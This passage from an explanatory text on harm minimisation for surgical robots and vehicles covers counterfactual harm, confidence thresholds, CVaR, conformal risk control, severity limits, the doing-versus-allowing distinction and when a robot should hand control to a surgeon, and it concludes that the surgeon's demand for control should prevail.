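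Richens and colleagues reply that doctors would call the mild treatment less effective for those patients, not harmful. They add that their default is only a baseline, like the control group in a trial. They also argue that the rival definition counts too many people as having caused harm. Suppose an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier. The officer could not have saved him, but by the rival definition the officer harmed him.

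Counting the people harmed can also lead to circular choices. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) give a hypothetical tuberculosis example in *Counterfactual Harm*. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two-thirds do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that switched whenever the new option helped at least as many patients as it harmed could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average welfare instead, which always gives a consistent ranking. The score with λ also avoids circular choices if the default stays the same throughout, since each option then gets a single number. A manufacturer that claims its robot minimises harm should therefore name the default. For most operations,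 the natural default is the surgeon who would otherwise operate.

### How sure a machine must be

Suppose a correct action gains B and a wrong one costs L, compared with not acting. If the action is correct with probability P, acting is worthwhile when the expected gain is at least the expected loss:

P × B ≥ (1 − P) × L

Solving for P gives the threshold:

P ≥ L / (L + B)

If a wrong cut does 99 times as much harm as a right cut does good, the robot should cut only if it is at least 99% sure. If the ratio is 99,999 to one, it must be at least 99.999% sure.

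This treats doing nothing as free. If abstaining costs c, the threshold falls to (L − c)/(L + B). With L at 99, B at 1 and c at 9, it is 90%. In surgery, abstaining usually means that a surgeon takes over. If the surgeon is right with probability s and the handover costs k, the robot should act when:

P ≥ s − k / (L + B)

If a surgeon is right 99.5% of the time, and handing over to the surgeon does as much harm as a correct cut does good, the robot should make the cut itself when it is more than 98.5% likely to be right. This holds even when the surgeon is more accurate, because the handover itself does harm.

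All these rules need calibrated probabilities, which means that about 99% of the cuts to which the robot assigns 99% are correct. Suppose it assigns 99% to 10,000 cuts, but only 97% are correct. It gains 9,700 from the correct cuts and loses 29,700 from the 300 wrong ones. If 99% had been correct, it would have broken even.

Engineers can check a surgical robot's claim of 99% confidence with a few hundred cuts made at that confidence, but checking a claim of 99.999% would take about 300,000 cuts made at that higher confidence, all without an error. Even if the robot is well calibrated on average, its 99% can be far too high for a small group of patients, such as those with an unusual duct.

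A stricter threshold sends more patients to surgeons. Suppose the robot is at least 99% sure in 950 of 1,000 operations, but at least 99.9% sure in only 600. Raising the threshold from 99% to 99.9% increases handovers from 50 to 400. If the hospital has surgeons free for only 100, the other 300 patients have to wait. The surgeons would also receive the hardest cases, so the hospital should measure s on those cases, not on ordinary ones.

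### Weighing the worst outcomes

A rule based on averages treats a 1% chance of losing 500 the same as a certain loss of 5. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks instead at the average loss in the worst share α of cases. For a loss X, it is:

CVaR = minimum over t of [t + average of max(X − t, 0) / α]

The t that gives the minimum is the cut-off above which the worst cases begin.

Suppose a fast cutting plan has a 1% chance of causing an injury as bad as 500 extra minutes under anaesthetic, and otherwise does no harm. A slow plan never causes the injury but always takes 6 minutes longer. The fast plan has the lower expected loss, at 5 minutes against 6. But the injury occurs in a fifth of the fast plan's worst 5% of operations, so the average loss in that group is 100 minutes, while the slow plan's is still 6. A team that chose the plan with the lower average loss in the worst 5% of operations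 (the CVaR) would choose the slow plan.

CVaR also offers some protection if the estimated probabilities are wrong. As *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, it equals the highest average loss that can result from reweighting the outcomes' probabilities within a set limit. With α at 5%, no outcome may become more than 20 times as likely as estimated. If the injury were 20 times as common, the fast plan's expected loss would indeed be 100 minutes. But CVaR doesn't protect against a failure that nobody included in the model, because reweighting can't raise an estimated probability of zero.

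The choice of α matters most when failures are very rare. If the injury happened once in 100,000 operations, the worst 5% would be almost entirely operations in which nothing went wrong. To focus on the injury, the team would need an α close to one in 100,000, and hundreds of thousands of operations to estimate the result.

Engineers can also set a limit on CVaR. If the average peak force in the worst 1% of operations is below 5 newtons, the force can exceed 5 newtons in at most 1% of operations. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) gives the equivalent rule for four-legged robots.

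Training a robot to minimise CVaR is harder than training it to minimise average loss. An average loss can be split into the loss at this step and the expected loss afterwards. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) notes that the CVaR of a whole run can't be split this way, because whether a run is among the worst depends on everything that happens in it. Their method adds a variable to the robot's description of its situation so that the robot can learn from a reward at every step.

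A risk setting that suits one environment may not suit another. According to *DiffCVaR* (2026), robots with a fixed setting can become too cautious among dense, fast-moving obstacles. Other robots learn from experience how cautious to be, but their designers can usually offer only test results as evidence of safety, not a formal guarantee.

### Bounding the average loss

Conformal risk control uses past cases to choose how cautious a system should be. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a trained model and a setting that makes it more cautious, such as the width of the margin a robot cuts around a tumour. They test each setting on n past cases and choose the least cautious one that satisfies:

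(total loss over the n cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here B is the largest possible loss in one case, and α is the target. The average loss in the next case is then at most α, however bad the model is.

Suppose the loss is the fraction of the tumour that the robot leaves behind, so B is 1. If a hospital has 99 past cases and a target of 5%, the total loss may not exceed 4 (100 × 0.05 − 1).

| Margin | Total loss over 99 cases | Meets the target? |
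|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 9 | No |
| 4 mm | 5 | No |
| 6 mm | 3.5 | Yes |
| 8 mm | 2 | Yes, but removes more healthy tissue than necessary |

The hospital chooses 6 millimetres. For a target of 0.1%, it would need at least 999 past cases, and the robot would have to remove the whole tumour in every one.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that outlines growths in images of the bowel. They chose the setting using 1,000 images, aiming to miss no more than 10% of each growth on average, and measured the result on 781 other images. Over 1,000 random divisions of the images, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, the model missed more than 10% in nearly half of the divisions. The guarantee covers the average over all divisions, so a particular hospital could do worse.

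The guarantee doesn't protect each patient. A robot meets a target of leaving 5% of each tumour on average if it removes 90 tumours completely and leaves half of each of ten others. The guarantee also assumes that new patients resemble past ones. Randomly dividing the same set of images can't test this assumption, and a hospital with a new camera or different patients would need fresh cases.

The method also requires that more caution never increases the loss. A wider margin leaves less tumour behind but removes more kidney, so a loss that counts both may fall and then rise as the margin widens. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest replacing each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but may leave the hospital with no useful setting that passes. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such losses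 if the chosen setting is stable, meaning roughly that adding or removing one patient hardly changes it. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares ways to correct the loss.

Hospitals could also use the method to limit counterfactual harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that require an expert to choose from a shortlist. Such a system causes harm if the expert would have chosen correctly alone but chooses wrongly from the shortlist, for example because it omits the right answer. The team could cap how often this happens, but the exact estimate assumes that shortening a list never turns a correct choice into a wrong one if the right answer stays on it. Nobody can verify this assumption for an individual decision. In data from two studies of human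 experts, the team found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

### Limits on severity

Limiting the damage from any single failure works even if nobody knows the failure rate. The limit holds whether the robot fails once in 100 operations or once in a million.

| Limit | Surgical robot | Vehicle or weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Force | A clutch that slips if the arm pushes too hard | A train door too weak to crush a hand |
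| Speed | A cutting needle that can't move faster than 2 mm per second | A low top speed near schools |
| Energy | A cauterising tool with a low maximum power | A small warhead |
| Reach | A needle too short to pass through the organ | Little fuel and few missiles |

Limiting speed is especially useful because the energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed. At half its speed, the Uber test car in Tempe would have hit the pedestrian with a quarter of the energy.

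A limit on harm should not depend on the component that might fail. A radiotherapy machine built only for electron treatment could not have delivered the Therac-25's overdoses, whatever its software did.

Limits on severity work best where harmful actions need more force, speed or reach than useful ones. Suppose a robot needs 3 newtons to move a duct aside, and the duct tears at 8. A clutch that slips at 5 prevents the tear and still lets the robot work. But cutting the main bile duct may take no more force than cutting the cystic duct, so no force limit can allow one and prevent the other. The clutch can also get in the way in an emergency, if stopping a bleeding artery takes 7 newtons. Finally, a limit caps the harm from each failure but doesn't reduce the number of failures, so a fault shared by 10,000 robots could still injure 10,000 patients.

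### Doing and allowing harm

Most people think it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. One explanation is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But in a case the philosopher Philippa Foot described in 1967, most people think the driver of a runaway tram may steer away from five people on the track and towards one. The number of deaths alone therefore doesn't determine whether either act is permissible.

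A designer who gives harm extra weight and uses "do nothing" as the default builds this distinction into the machine. Suppose the risky treatment is the only one available. Out of every 100 patients, it saves 40 who would have died and kills 10 who would have lived. If the extra weight, λ, is above 3, the machine will leave everyone untreated, and 30 more patients in every 100 will die than if it had treated them all.

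There are good reasons to make a machine reluctant to cause harm. People have a stronger claim not to be injured than to be rescued, and a machine that is allowed to injure someone whenever its calculations favour it is dangerous when those calculations are wrong. But these reasons are much weaker when the same patient faces the risks of both action and inaction and has agreed to surgery. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline once a robot has opened an artery, so the default during an operation should be competent care. The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it matters more when a machine would endanger one person to protect another who is not involved, as a car does if it swerves onto a pavement to save its passenger.

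Dilemmas like the runaway tram, often discussed in debates about self-driving cars, assume that there are only two options and that it is certain who will die under each. The Uber car's software could not consistently identify the pedestrian. Braking earlier would have helped her far more than applying a theory of whom to save. In 2017, a German government ethics commission also gave priority to preventing such dilemmas. It rejected choosing between victims by age or sex, but accepted that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries could be justified.

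Designers sometimes create the dilemma themselves by ruling out an option that could have avoided harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its makers assume that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence without alerting him. Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. The harm was justified if the only options were hitting the fence or hitting the other car, as the manufacturer assumed. But Bob can argue that with a warning he would have avoided both, in which case the harm was needless.

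Ordinary design settings also divide risk between people. A car that brakes at every unclear shape protects pedestrians but may cause rear-end crashes. Engineers have to choose how readily the car brakes, even if no car ever faces a trolley problem.

### When handing over is riskier

Human override and harm minimisation can recommend different actions. Suppose a patient starts to bleed during an operation. If the robot continues, it can stop the bleeding at once, and the total risk of serious harm is 2%. A surgeon would finish the operation with a risk of only 0.5% but needs four minutes to take over, and each minute of bleeding adds 1%. The risk of handing over is therefore about:

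4 × 1% + 0.5% = 4.5%

Handing over to the more skilful operator more than doubles the patient's risk. The table shows how far each number would have to change, with the others fixed, for handing over to be the safer choice.

| | In the example | Handing over is safer if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take over | 4 minutes | Less than 1.5 minutes |
| Risk from each minute of bleeding | 1% | Less than about 0.4% |
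| Robot's risk | 2% | More than 4.5% |
| Surgeon's risk | 0.5% | No value is low enough, because the bleeding alone adds 4% |
| Harm from an operating error, compared with harm from bleeding | The same | More than about 2.7 times as bad |

The robot's 2% is probably the least reliable of these numbers. If it is an average over all operations, it may be much too low for a patient who is bleeding unexpectedly. Even 60 similar emergencies without a failure would give an upper bound of about 5%, and a team that used this bound would hand over.

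A surgical robot should not refuse if the surgeon demands control, because the estimate behind its refusal may come from the component that is failing. It can display the risks and recommend continuing, but the surgeon may have seen something the robot did not detect.

The hospital can do more to resolve the conflict before the operation. If the surgeon stands beside the patient and can take over in one minute, the risk of handing over falls to 1.5%. If the surgeon still needs four minutes but the robot can first clamp the vessel and cut the bleeding risk to 0.2% a minute, the risk of handing over falls to 1.3%. Either change makes handing over the safer choice.
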